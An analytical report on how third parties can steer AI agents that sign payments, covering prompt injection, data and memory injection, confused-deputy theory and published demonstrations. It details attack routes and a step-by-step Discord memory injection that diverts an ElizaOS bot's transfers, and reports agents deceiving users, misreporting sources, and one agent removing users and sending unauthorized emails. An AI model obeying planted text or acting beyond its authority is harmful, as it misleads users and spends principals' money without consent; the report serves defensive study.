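# How third parties can shape what an AI agent believes and signs

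## How an AI agent comes to sign something

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let the text it produces carry out actions such as editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some principals now give their agents the means to make commitments for them: a cryptographic key that controls a wallet, a card credential, or a mandate, which is a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. *Wallet setup*, a developers' guide from the blockchain network Base, describes agents that hold funds, pay for services and sign messages to prove where a request came from. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the assets managed by bots built with a single open-source framework, ElizaOS, at more than $25 million.

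An agent decides what to approve from its context, which is everything the model receives at the moment of decision: the principal's request, data fetched by the agent's tools, stored knowledge and the record of past interactions. Third parties, meaning anyone other than the principal and the operator who runs the agent, write a good deal of that material. Some are attackers, but most are ordinary suppliers, website owners and correspondents whose data may be right or wrong. If what they write changes what the agent believes, it can also change what the agent signs. ("Believes" here means only that the agent's reasoning and actions treat something as true, and makes no claim about inner experience.) A key's effective authorization, meaning what people can in practice get the key to approve and which people can do it, can then differ from what the key's owner meant to allow.

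### What the agent reads

Suppose the owner of a joinery workshop tells her agent to pay the timber merchant's September invoice. The agent has a wallet that holds USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that starts at this point. The agent program adds the request to a context that already contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and descriptions of the tools, then sends the whole context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. If it returns a call, the program runs the tool, adds the response to the context and sends the context back. This repeats until the model treats the task as complete. Each pass adds text from more authors to the context, with no enforced boundary between the owner's words and everyone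 else's.

The request is the best-protected part. The owner typed it, the developer wrote the system prompt, and Choi and colleagues assume that an outsider can alter neither. That assumption suits a private assistant but not an agent that answers the public, such as the ElizaOS bots that take messages on the chat service Discord and the social network X, because a stranger can write to such an agent directly.

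Next the agent searches the owner's mailbox and finds the invoice. In Choi and colleagues' example format, the email tool returns each message as a record with an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The email service generates the identifier and the sender, but whoever sent the message wrote the subject and the body. The payment depends on the amount due and the merchant's wallet address, which are both in the body, so the sender controls them. A fraudster could have sent the invoice from a similar-looking address, or broken into the merchant's real account, in which case the sender field would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the fraud.

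The agent then opens the merchant's website to check the address. Some of the page's content may come from people other than the merchant. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that operate web browsers, lists blog comments, product reviews and social media posts as places where an outsider can put text that an agent may read. For agents that work from screenshots, it also lists adverts and images. A person looking at the same page might not notice the text. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, injected text need not be visible to humans as long as the model parses it.

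The last source is the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, which may include the address it paid in August. Anyone who supplied text in those sessions may have shaped the notes, so they may be less safe than they seem, even though the agent wrote them. ElizaOS keeps the conversation history of all its sessions, users and connected apps in one external database, and Patlan and colleagues showed that a message left on Discord could change how a bot handled a payment request on X. Someone with write access to the database can edit the history directly. Both attacks are forms of memory injection, which means planting false or hostile entries in an agent's stored history, where they affect later sessions.

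### Instructions obeyed and premises accepted

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party misleading a model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation. In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends the instructions through the channel that carries users' requests. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material that the agent will retrieve, such as an email or a web page, and needs no access to the agent. A stranger would have to message the workshop's agent to attack it directly, but could attack it indirectly just by emailing the owner.

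Text that arrives by the same route can carry either an instruction or a false premise. The invoice email might tell any assistant processing it to send the wallet's whole balance to some address. An agent that complies has abandoned the owner's task for the attacker's. Or the email might falsely claim that the merchant has changed wallets and give a new address. An agent that believes this still tries to do what the owner asked, and pays the September invoice in the right amount and on time, but to the wrong person. Its reasoning would look sensible and routine in a log.

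Choi and colleagues study one version of the false premise, which they call agent data injection. The attacker's text passes for data that the tool or service generated. For example, the body of one email may contain what the model takes to be a second email from a sender the owner trusts. They found that most existing defences against planted instructions did not reliably stop planted data, because those defences are designed to keep the model from reading data as a command, and planted data works without being read as one. They class both attacks as indirect prompt injection. To keep the two distinct, this report uses that name only for planted instructions, and uses Patlan and colleagues' wider term, context manipulation, for any change someone makes to an agent's context in order to change what the agent does. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test environment for AI security agents, divides its traps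 in a similar way. Some are meant to make the agent follow an instruction, while others fabricate evidence or push it towards a wrong hypothesis.

Real attacks often mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting, mentions documents the recipient supposedly flagged, and claims that the recipient's assistant is fully authorized to process employee profiles. It then asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside interface. The false premises make the instruction look like part of the job. In testing, the email worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI concludes that detecting such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

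Current models do not fall for every fake invoice. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which proposes a way to check transactions before a wallet signs them, tested two Claude models, an Opus and a Haiku. Each operated a wallet in ten tasks, six of which contained planted material. Both ignored a spoofed invoice with an attacker's address, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) that appeared in documentation. Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a rate, and the models may have been more careful because they had been told, truthfully, that they were on a research testbed. Still, the results suggest that models may trust documentation more than invoices. People have learned to distrust invoices with new payment details, and models may have picked that up from them, whereas a careful agent would consult documentation to find the right address.

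### From proposal to signature

The model now writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function, a recipient, an asset and an amount. The recipient and amount come from the context, and some of the software between the model and the wallet may still change them before any money moves. USDC contracts count in millionths of a dollar, so an invoice for $1,840 becomes 1,840,000,000 units. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, warns that an agent can reason correctly and still produce a wrong transaction because of an encoding error, a unit conversion error, or tampering with the intermediate steps. Sometimes the payee supplies the details. Under x402, a protocol for payments over the web, the merchant's server sends the agent a list of payment requirements with the network, asset, recipient and amount (You, Joshi and colleagues, *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*,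 2026).

The tool call goes to the wallet, the software that holds the key and signs. Until then, the model has only used the text it was given to make a probabilistic estimate of what the owner wants. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) places the system's most security-critical boundary at this step, because the wallet turns that estimate into an authorization with fixed effects.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, sets out the procedure. The signing software usually runs the data through a hash function, which condenses it into a short digest, and then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the data, the signature and the public key can check that they match, and the check fails if someone has changed even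 one digit of an amount in the data. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a plain-language overview, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

Ellison and Schneier (2000) pointed out in *Risks of PKI* that a digital signature proves only that Alice's private key signed a message, not that Alice did. Malicious code on her computer could sign documents without her knowledge. Even if every signature required her approval, the code could wait until she approved one document and then sign another, leaving her to prove that she had not signed it. That attack requires infecting her computer. If an AI agent signs for her, an attacker can skip that step, because the agent bases its decisions on text that strangers can write. The agent can work exactly as its developers built it and still sign something because of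 what a stranger wrote.

So the signature on the workshop's payment proves that this key approved these bytes, with this recipient and amount. It does not prove that the owner wanted the money to go there, that the address belongs to the timber merchant, or that any timber arrived. Later steps in the payment cannot establish these things either. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) observes that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain by fixed rules, can enforce a spending limit but cannot tell whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent.

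Wallet providers put much of their effort into hiding the key from the model. Base explains that a key that appears in an agent's conversation can end up in logs or caches, and anyone who extracts it can take everything in the wallet. Coinbase promises on its *Agentic Wallets* page that private keys never reach the agent's prompt or the model. Circle's *Agent Wallets* documentation promises the same for the shares into which Circle splits each key. This protection is useful because someone who steals a key can sign anything, at any time, without the agent, while someone who can only write to the agent has to get it to ask for each signature.

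Under the arrangement in Base's guide, the agent never sees the private key but can still request transactions, which is all an attacker needs. ElizaOS also managed the keys and kept them from the model. Patlan and colleagues found that this protected the keys from leaking but did not keep the model from being deceived into calling the wallet tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a system that an attacker can induce to use its own authority for the attacker's benefit, and the model is inherently confusable because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data. Fortune (2025) quoted the view of OpenAI, which sells agents, that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

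A wallet can also apply policy checks, rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model. Coinbase offers caps on an agent's spending per session and per transaction. A cap limits the loss, but it would not stop the diverted timber payment, because the amount is correct. A list of permitted payees would stop that payment, unless the agent can edit the list.

### Settlement, and what the owner can undo

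Once the wallet has signed, nobody can alter the payment without invalidating the signature, though other parties may still decide when to submit it. Under x402, a service called a facilitator verifies and submits payments for the merchant. It compares the signed recipient and amount with the payment requirements, which the merchant wrote, but it never receives the owner's instructions. If the requirements contain a fraudster's address, a payment to that address matches them and settles.

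Agents also sign or approve things other than transfers of this kind, and the owner's chances of getting out of a bad commitment vary a good deal.

| What the agent signs or approves | Effect | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain transfer | Moves tokens to an address | No, unless the recipient sends them back |
| Blockchain allowance | Lets a named spender move tokens later, up to a set amount | She can revoke what remains, but not recover what the spender has moved |
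| Card payment under a mandate | Lets a merchant charge a card within stated terms | Often, through a refund or a dispute with the card issuer, within time limits |
| Contract or order | Creates an obligation | Sometimes, by agreement, under a cancellation term or through a court |
| Account change, such as a new payee or password | Alters who can do what from then on | Usually, if she still has access; not what others did in the meantime |

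Patlan and colleagues stress that blockchain transactions are irreversible, so a manipulated agent can cause an immediate and permanent loss. Card payments are easier to reverse because of the institutions around them. Ellison and Schneier wrote in 2000 that it was credit-card rules that protected online shoppers. Agents' purchases may come to use more cryptography. In AP2, a protocol for such purchases, the person approves one mandate, another fixes the contents of the cart, and the agent's key signs a third for the payment. These signed records can help settle a dispute over who approved what, but it is still up to the merchant, the card issuer or a court to return the money.

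An account change does no visible damage on the day it is made. If the workshop's agent adds the fraudster's address to the list of approved payees, the October invoice will pass a check that would have stopped the September one.

Allowances are easy to misread, even for an owner who inspects what her wallet is about to sign. In an example from You and colleagues, a person asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most 25 dollars by Friday. The wallet receives a request to sign a permit that names the merchant's address, exactly 25 USDC and a Friday deadline. Every field matches the instructions, and a simulation of the transaction shows no change in the balance. But the permit creates an allowance, and Friday is only the last day for submitting the permit. The allowance itself does not expire, so whoever controls the merchant's key, including a thief who steals it a year later, can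 move the 25 USDC to any address. The buyer can revoke the allowance before the money is moved, but only if she knows it exists.

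## What theory says about who controls a signature

The fraudster who diverts the timber payment has some power over what the workshop signs, even though he never touches its key. A 2025 formal model of attacks on agents helps determine how much power he has, as does the older literature on access control, the rules for which people or programs may use what on a computer.

### A model of context manipulation

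Patlan and colleagues, who attacked the ElizaOS bots, write an agent's context as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the users' prompts, d is external data such as web pages and price feeds, k is fixed knowledge and h is the history of past interactions. The language model is a function that takes a context and gives a probability to every sequence of actions open to the agent. The agent carries out the most probable sequence. Its actions then change the context: a search adds text to d and a payment adds a record to h.

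An attacker inserts a change δ, with size ‖δ‖ of at most β, into one or more parts of the context c, which gives c′ = c ⊕ δ. The attacker wants a high P(a′ | c′), the probability of a particular action a′ given the altered context. This counts as an attack only if a′ is outside Aˡ(c), the set of actions that are legitimate in the original context.

| Attack | Part that changes | What it looks like at the workshop |
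|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | p | A stranger messages the agent through the channel meant for its users |
| Indirect prompt injection | d | A stranger emails the owner, and the agent reads the email |
| Direct memory injection | h | Someone with access to the database edits the record of the August payment |
| Indirect memory injection | h, by way of an earlier p or d | An email in August leads the agent to note a false address, which it reads back in September |

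A false claim in an email changes d just as a planted instruction does, so the formula covers both.

The list of parts depends on how developers built the agent. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied Agent-E, a web-browsing agent that keeps nothing between sessions but writes itself a plan for each task. They counted the plan as a fifth part of the context and inserted their own steps into it. An outsider may be able to alter anything an agent reads back. The limit on the size of δ gives little protection, because swapping one Ethereum address for another changes at most 42 characters and can redirect the payment of an entire invoice.

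### Who decides what is legitimate

Suppose the owner also tells her agent to buy a pallet of oak whenever the price drops below $2,000. The price drops and the agent buys. As in an attack, new data has changed d and made an improbable action probable, but this purchase belongs to the legitimate set. The definition therefore depends on that set, and the formal statement gives no method for deciding what belongs in it.

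One possible test for an attack is whether the action departs from the model's normal behaviour. In the version of their paper for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference, Patlan and colleagues describe the attacker's chosen action as one "that would be unlikely under a clean context". This test can flag honest payments and miss thefts. A model gives almost no probability to a payment address it has never read, so the first honest payment to any new supplier is unlikely until the supplier's invoice arrives. And if a model habitually signs unlimited allowances when a small one would do, signing one is likely even under a clean context, so a thief who exploits the habit does not count as an attacker. Someone also has to decide which text is clean before applying the test, and that is most of the original problem.

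The notation Aˡ(c) suggests another candidate, the context itself, but attackers can manipulate it. Patlan and colleagues describe an attack in which fake social media accounts promote a token until a trading agent buys it at an inflated price. If the owner told the agent to trade on social media sentiment, the purchase is legitimate given that context, even though the agent followed its instructions on a false premise.

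In the experiments, the researchers act as the principal. They write each user's task and each attacker's goal in advance, then check the agent's actions against them. A real principal usually gives less detail. The instruction "Pay the timber merchant's September invoice" makes a payment to anyone else illegitimate, but it doesn't specify the merchant's payment address. The principal also has to supply that address or point the agent to a source of addresses that outsiders cannot change.

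An attacker can get past a model that checks whether each step fits the user's request by writing steps that look like something the user would want. Agent-E's planning component does something like this check, and it usually rejected crude insertions, such as a step in a recipe search that sent the user's address to an outside site. The researchers got around it with a chain of steps that each followed from the one before: find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and send the address to the attacker's site.

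### A deputy with two masters

The access-control literature starts from a program that caused damage while working as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output destroyed the billing information.

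The user had no right to write to that file, and the compiler had no reason to. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the user who ran it and another from the licence, and could not state which it meant to use for which file. Of the obvious repairs, a ban on names in SYSX would have blocked legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would have needed constant updating. Staff added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

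The workshop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the owner's authority to spend, and it takes the payee's address from an invoice, which is a proper place for that address. The wallet receives a request from an agent that is allowed to spend, so it signs the transaction.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and also carries the right to use it. A user gives the compiler a capability for her own output file. She has none for the billing file, so she cannot give the compiler one. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) compares two Unix commands that can both copy a file. The command *cp* receives two file names as text, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. The command *cat*, used with redirection, receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, and needs access to nothing else. The instruction "Pay the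 timber merchant" works like *cp*, because the owner supplies a name and the agent works out whom it refers to while holding the power to pay anyone. An instruction that worked like *cat* would give the agent the right to pay only one particular address, which the owner chose before the agent read anything.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they describe as the first formal account of when a program is free of confused deputy attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted results. Some defences for agents are also based on information-flow integrity.

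### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes *permission*, a direct right to use something, from *authority*, the ability to cause effects on it either directly or through others. In his example, Alice has permission to write to a password file and Bob does not. But Bob has permission to talk to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text he asks her to into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without having permission. Miller and Shapiro had drawn the same distinction in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) and credited it to a 1979 paper by Bishop and Snyder. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, call the definitions in Miller's thesis informal and propose formal ones.

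If the agent takes Alice's place and the signing key replaces the file, a list of who may use the key would show the wallet software, with the agent allowed to send it requests. The fraudster isn't on the list. He can only email the workshop, as anyone can. But if the agent pays addresses it finds in emails, he has authority over the key. In Miller's example Alice knowingly goes along with Bob, but the definition doesn't require that, so the fraudster can also have authority through an agent that is mistaken.

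*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test in which someone other than the owner gained this kind of authority over Ash, an agent that managed a Discord channel. The outsider proposed that they write a "constitution" for the channel together. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory file, and the outsider kept permission to edit it. That permission covered only one text file, but Ash read whatever the outsider wrote there. The outsider later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways, and Ash tried to shut down other agents, removed users from the server and sent unauthorized emails.

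Miller also explains that an audit of permissions can wrongly pass a system as safe because it misses indirect access. Computing exactly what authority Bob will end up with is intractable, because it depends on how the programs between him and the file behave. An analyst can instead compute a larger set that is certain to include all the authority he will have. If the dangerous access isn't in that set, Bob won't have it. The crudest version assumes that any path of permissions from Bob to the file might give him access. A tighter version takes into account the behaviour of the programs the analyst is prepared to rely on.

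### Effective authorization, stated precisely

Neither Patlan nor Miller uses the term effective authorization, but their ideas combine into a definition of it. For a party i, let D(i) be all the changes that i can make to the agent's context, given what i can write to. Let c be the context without those changes. Let R be the actions that the policy checks refuse, and let τ (tau) be the probability below which the owner is willing to ignore a risk. Then the effective authorization of party i is

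E(i) = { a : P(a | c) < τ ≤ P(a | c ⊕ δ) for some δ in D(i) } − R

E(i), the effective authorization of party i, is every action that i can turn from a negligible possibility into a real one by writing where i can write, except those that the policy checks refuse. The merchant should have some effective authorization over the workshop's key, and does, because its invoice is supposed to cause a payment. The problem is any action in E(i) outside the legitimate set, which, as before, has to come from the owner.

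Suppose an agent checks three data sources before paying an invoice: the latest email about it, the merchant's website, and the agent's own notes. The possible payees are the timber merchant (T), a hardware supplier the workshop also uses (H), and a fraudster (X). The amount stays at $1,840. The agent pays whichever address at least two sources give, and asks the owner if all three differ. Without interference, all three give T.

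| What the party can write to | Payees it can bring about with no policy check | With a list that permits only T and H |
|---|---|---|
| The email | None | None |
| The email and the website | H or X | H |
| The email, and the notes by way of an email in August | H or X | H |

A stranger who can only send this month's email cannot control the signature, because the website and the notes both contradict him and the agent goes with the majority. The stranger in the last row also has permission only to send email, but he has more authority because he wrote earlier and the agent copied what he wrote into a source that it treats as separate.

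The middle row fits either a thief who has broken into the merchant's email and website or the merchant itself. If the merchant has moved to a new wallet, X is its own address and the payment is legitimate. The effective authorization is the same in both cases, and the agent can't tell them apart from anything in its context.

A list of permitted payees rules out paying X but still allows paying H, the hardware supplier. Sending the timber money to H gains the fraudster nothing unless the two are working together, but it leaves the timber merchant unpaid. If the agent can edit the list, the calculation must also cover sequences of actions, such as adding X and then paying it. Patlan and colleagues point out that attackers may also talk the user into changing the list.

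So far we have assumed that the agent always follows its two-out-of-three rule. That's fair if ordinary code enforces the rule, but a model that only has the rule in its instructions will usually follow it and may not always. Suppose the model acts on the email alone in 2 per cent of attempts. An owner who set τ at 1 per cent would have to put X back in the first row, because that rate exceeds her limit. If the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends fifty emails has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

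In Miller's terms, the owner is choosing which components to rely on. She can usually rely on a spending cap in ordinary code, because its behaviour is fixed and someone can inspect it. If she doesn't rely on the model at all, she should assume that anyone who can send the agent one email can obtain any signature the policy checks would allow. Whether that is too pessimistic depends on how well a model can learn to distinguish instructions it should obey from text it should only read.

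### Data and instructions

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is pessimistic about preventing prompt injection in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a web form and a database executes it as a command. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so the database never executes the data. A language model has no place for such a barrier, because it predicts each token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the owner's request and the stranger's email.

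Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions over data, mark the data so that it stands out, or scan it with a detector. David C accepts that these measures make attacks less likely to succeed, though an attacker can rephrase a message in endless ways to get past a filter. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that designers should limit what a manipulated system can do. He also concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk may be a poor use of a language model.

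The argument establishes that a model's architecture gives no guarantee, but not how often a well-trained model will fail. A failure rate can fall a long way without reaching zero. The argument also doesn't address false premises. A parameterised query stops a database from executing a supplier's address as a command, but the database will still store a wrong address.

One reply is that human clerks are deceived too. Miller traces people's vulnerability to phishing to internet domain names, which are text that strangers can imitate, so a clerk who pays a fake invoice has made the same kind of mistake as the agent. Firms employ clerks anyway and add controls, such as a second signature or a phone call to the supplier. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of safety before an agent may spend any money, but it is a weaker argument that agents are no worse than clerks. A fraudster cannot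 practise on a copy of the clerk, but he can often buy access to the model behind an agent and refine his email until it works. David C advises organisations to watch for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to hone their attacks. If attackers do this on their own copy of the agent, the victim's logs will contain only the successful attempt.

The other reply is that training may narrow the gap, and some evidence supports it. Patlan and colleagues retrained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory injections and 3,000 ordinary requests. In a test of 121 memory injections across 31 single-step tasks, successful attacks fell from 103 (85.1 per cent) before retraining to two (1.7 per cent) after it. The model also did slightly better than before on the same tasks without an attack. These results count against any view that models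 cannot learn to discount planted text. But the attacks came ready-made from the researchers' own benchmark, and a real attacker would adapt to the retrained model. Most work that people would give an agent also takes more than one step.

Training lowers P(a | c ⊕ δ), which shrinks E(i) for any given τ. Two successes in 121 may be tolerable for a wallet that holds $50, particularly if an attacker gets only a few tries. If the agent controls a firm's working capital and reads email from anyone, the same rate gives attackers a reason to keep trying.

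David C relays a design rule that doesn't require an estimate of the rate. The rule, from an exchange on X between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent that has read a stranger's email may then do only what the owner would let the stranger do. This closes the gap between permission and authority because the agent has no extra privileges for the stranger to use. It also restricts the agent heavily. The workshop's agent would lose the right to pay as soon as it opened the invoice, unless the owner, or code that never reads the email, supplied the address.

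## Demonstrations on working assistants and wallet agents

An outsider has effective authorization over an action if they can write something that makes the agent likely enough to take it. The most direct test is to write something and see whether the agent takes the action. Since 2023 researchers have tried this on Microsoft's search assistant, a wallet bot built with ElizaOS and a bank's customer assistant.

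A success in such a test is more informative than a failure. A success shows that a particular text worked on a particular system, and an attacker could have written the same text. A failure rules out only the text that the researcher tried. But one success gives little idea of how often the attack would work, which an owner needs to know before handing over a wallet. By the usual standard, a success rate is ruled out if it would produce the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time. One success in one attempt therefore rules out only rates below 5 per cent, and two in two rule out only rates below about 22 per cent, because 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05. Even these limits hold only if the researchers counted every attempt, but people who set out to show that an attack is possible often stop once they have a version that works.

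### Retrieved text as a program

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that an application then fetches for its user. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

They answer that processing untrusted retrieved text is like running untrusted code. Earlier researchers had compared language models to computers that execute programs written in ordinary language. The program normally comes from the developer and the user, but once an application adds web pages and emails to the same input, an outsider can write part of it. If the model also decides when to call other software, and with what arguments, the outsider's text can affect those calls. Security engineers call the equivalent flaw in ordinary software "arbitrary code execution".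 It is among the worst flaws because it lets an attacker make the machine do anything it is able to do.

The comparison describes what an attacker can reach better than how reliably he can reach it. A processor executes every valid instruction, while a model may ignore planted text or follow only some of it. Greshake and colleagues found that text planted in a software package's comments could influence GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, but it worked much less well inside larger applications. Planted text is also limited to what the application can do. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, could search the web and write to its user, so an attacker could use it for those things. If it had held a wallet, he could have tried to use that too.

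Greshake and colleagues describe four routes by which the text can arrive.

| Route | What the attacker does | Example at the joinery workshop | What the researchers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Publishes the text and waits for an application to retrieve it | A web page on timber prices that the agent finds in a search | Text in a web page open beside Bing Chat |
| Active | Sends the text | An email to the owner | An email to a simulated assistant |
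| User-driven | Gets the user to enter the text herself | A snippet that the owner copies from a website and pastes into her request | Nothing of their own; they cite an existing exploit |
| Hidden | Disguises the text or delivers it in stages | A short comment in a page's code that sends the agent to a second page | A two-stage attack on a simulated assistant, and an encoded text on Bing Chat |

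An attacker can combine hiding with any of the other routes. The user-driven route is a problem for defences that trust whatever the owner typed, because the attacker's text arrives as part of her request.

The researchers tested two kinds of system. The first was Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and, when opened in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions in the HTML comments of pages stored on their own computers and planted nothing on the public web. The second was a set of chat applications that they built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. These had tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes, but the tools returned prepared material and could not touch real systems. The researchers ran the applications at temperature zero, a setting at which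 the model picks its most probable output instead of sampling. A success there means that the planted text had changed the model's most likely response, though a slightly different page or question might have changed it back.

They sorted the threats into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and attacks on availability. Fraud, manipulated content and persistence (which they class as a form of intrusion) are most relevant to what a person or an agent comes to believe.

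In the fraud test, the planted text told Bing Chat to convince the user that she had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify her account to claim it. The text did not explain how, and Bing Chat came up with a time limit and urged her to hurry. In another test, the planted text told Bing Chat only to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played a journalist, and Bing Chat asked whether he published under a pen name or his own. An attacker could therefore state a goal and leave the persuasion to the model. But the researchers knew about the planted text, so the tests show what the assistant would write, not whether a real user would believe it. Greshake and colleagues add that some of the attempts were blatant.

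The tests of manipulated content targeted the assistant's main job of reporting what it found. In one, the researchers planted text instructing Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat did so and misreported a search result to match, though it summarised the same article correctly without the planted text. In another, they planted an instruction not to use The New York Times. When they asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat called it unreliable and searched for support. In one session it cited an article about the paper losing its verified badge on Twitter, which had nothing to do with the paper's accuracy.

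This is a problem for any agent that checks a claim by looking for a second source. The workshop's agent pays an address only if two of three sources give it. That rule helps if the sources are independent and the agent reads each one fairly, but the planted text had already influenced how Bing Chat read. The planted text in these tests was an instruction, though, so the tests don't establish that a false statement alone would bias an agent's checking in the same way.

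To test persistence, the researchers gave the GPT-4 application a simple store for notes. Planted text led the application to copy part of the attack into its notes. After they reset it, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from the notes. Then it followed the planted text again. The text only made it talk like a pirate, which is a harmless way to see whether an instruction has survived.

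Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* recounts how a researcher later did much the same thing to a commercial product, planting false entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory. He then built a version that made the ChatGPT app for macOS send him a copy of everything the user and the model wrote from then on. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a web link that hosted a malicious image.

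Greshake and colleagues presented qualitative evidence. They left measuring success rates to later work, because the rates would depend on what each user asked and how the conversation developed. They reported that their attack texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests that the assistants of early 2023 were easy targets. OpenAI has long since replaced both models used in the tests, so the results are no guide to how often an attack would work now. None of the systems could make a payment.

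These attack routes have kept working as models have been replaced. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that one team had recently got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, and another had got Grok, xAI's assistant, to leak users' chats. The attack on Grok still worked when the article appeared in August 2026, although xAI had known about it since June.

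### A public reply that moved real money

Patlan and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and, through a plugin (an add-on that handles one kind of task), to an Ethereum wallet on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value. The bot's job was to post and respond to replies. One reply asked it to send 0.001 ETH to what the writer called his other account, and the bot sent the coins. The researchers then repeated the request for Ethereum's main network, and the bot transferred real funds, worth a few dollars at most.

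The reply was an ordinary, undisguised request that rested on the false premise that its writer was entitled to spend from the wallet. The software didn't check whether the writer owned the wallet. Even the hardened version of the bot's prompt, which the researchers publish, requires the bot to include an action when a post asks for one on its list. If the original prompt had the same line, as seems likely, the bot was following its developers' instructions when it treated a stranger's post as an order. A conventional program that let anyone on X request a transfer would have lost the money too. This test is therefore better evidence of the risks of combining published components than of how easily a language model is fooled.

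Patlan and colleagues considered restricting the wallet plugin to safe operations, such as receiving funds and checking balances. This would have stopped the theft but also blocked every legitimate payment. They instead hardened the prompt in the X plugin. The new prompt put posts and threads from X between tags and told the model to treat anything between the tags as data, not instructions. It also warned that posts might contain harmful instructions, and told the model not to act on any transfer of funds it found in them.

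The hardened bot refused the request that had worked before. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the test doesn't show how much the tags contributed. A flat ban on transfers mentioned in posts might have been enough. They also tested the defence only on a text they already had. In the later conference version of their paper, Patlan and colleagues add that ElizaOS blocks many simple injections without hardening, and that it logs the attempts, which can make it more resistant to identical ones. The plain request may therefore have been less reliable than two successes suggest.

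### A memory planted on Discord

The hardened prompt failed once the bot's history affected its decisions, in one case without any attacker having altered that history. Patlan and colleagues found that if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, such as a direct connection to ElizaOS, none of their prompt-based defences on X stopped a malicious transfer request. ElizaOS stores successful transactions and loads them into later contexts, so the model seems to have treated the malicious request as another transfer of the same kind.

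An attacker can also write the history himself, because ElizaOS keeps one memory for all users and anyone who can talk to the bot can add to it. This design is deliberate, since developers use such bots in DAOs, online organisations whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain, and members expect the bot to remember past debates and decisions, whoever took part. Patlan and colleagues name Zerebro and Game by Virtuals as other agent platforms with a similar design.

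The attack that Patlan and colleagues ran on 4 March 2025 went as follows.

1. The attacker sends the bot a message on Discord, laid out like an extract from ElizaOS's own log. It contains a supposed administrator's order to send all transfers to one address, the bot's supposed agreement, and an example of the bot complying. The message ends with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The bot answers the question about flowers and takes no other action.
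3. ElizaOS saves the whole message in the database that all its plugins share.
4. A user on X asks the bot to send 0.001 ETH to an address that the user gives.
5. ElizaOS loads recent history into the context for this request, including the planted lines.
6. The model writes a transfer to the attacker's address, and the wallet plugin signs it.

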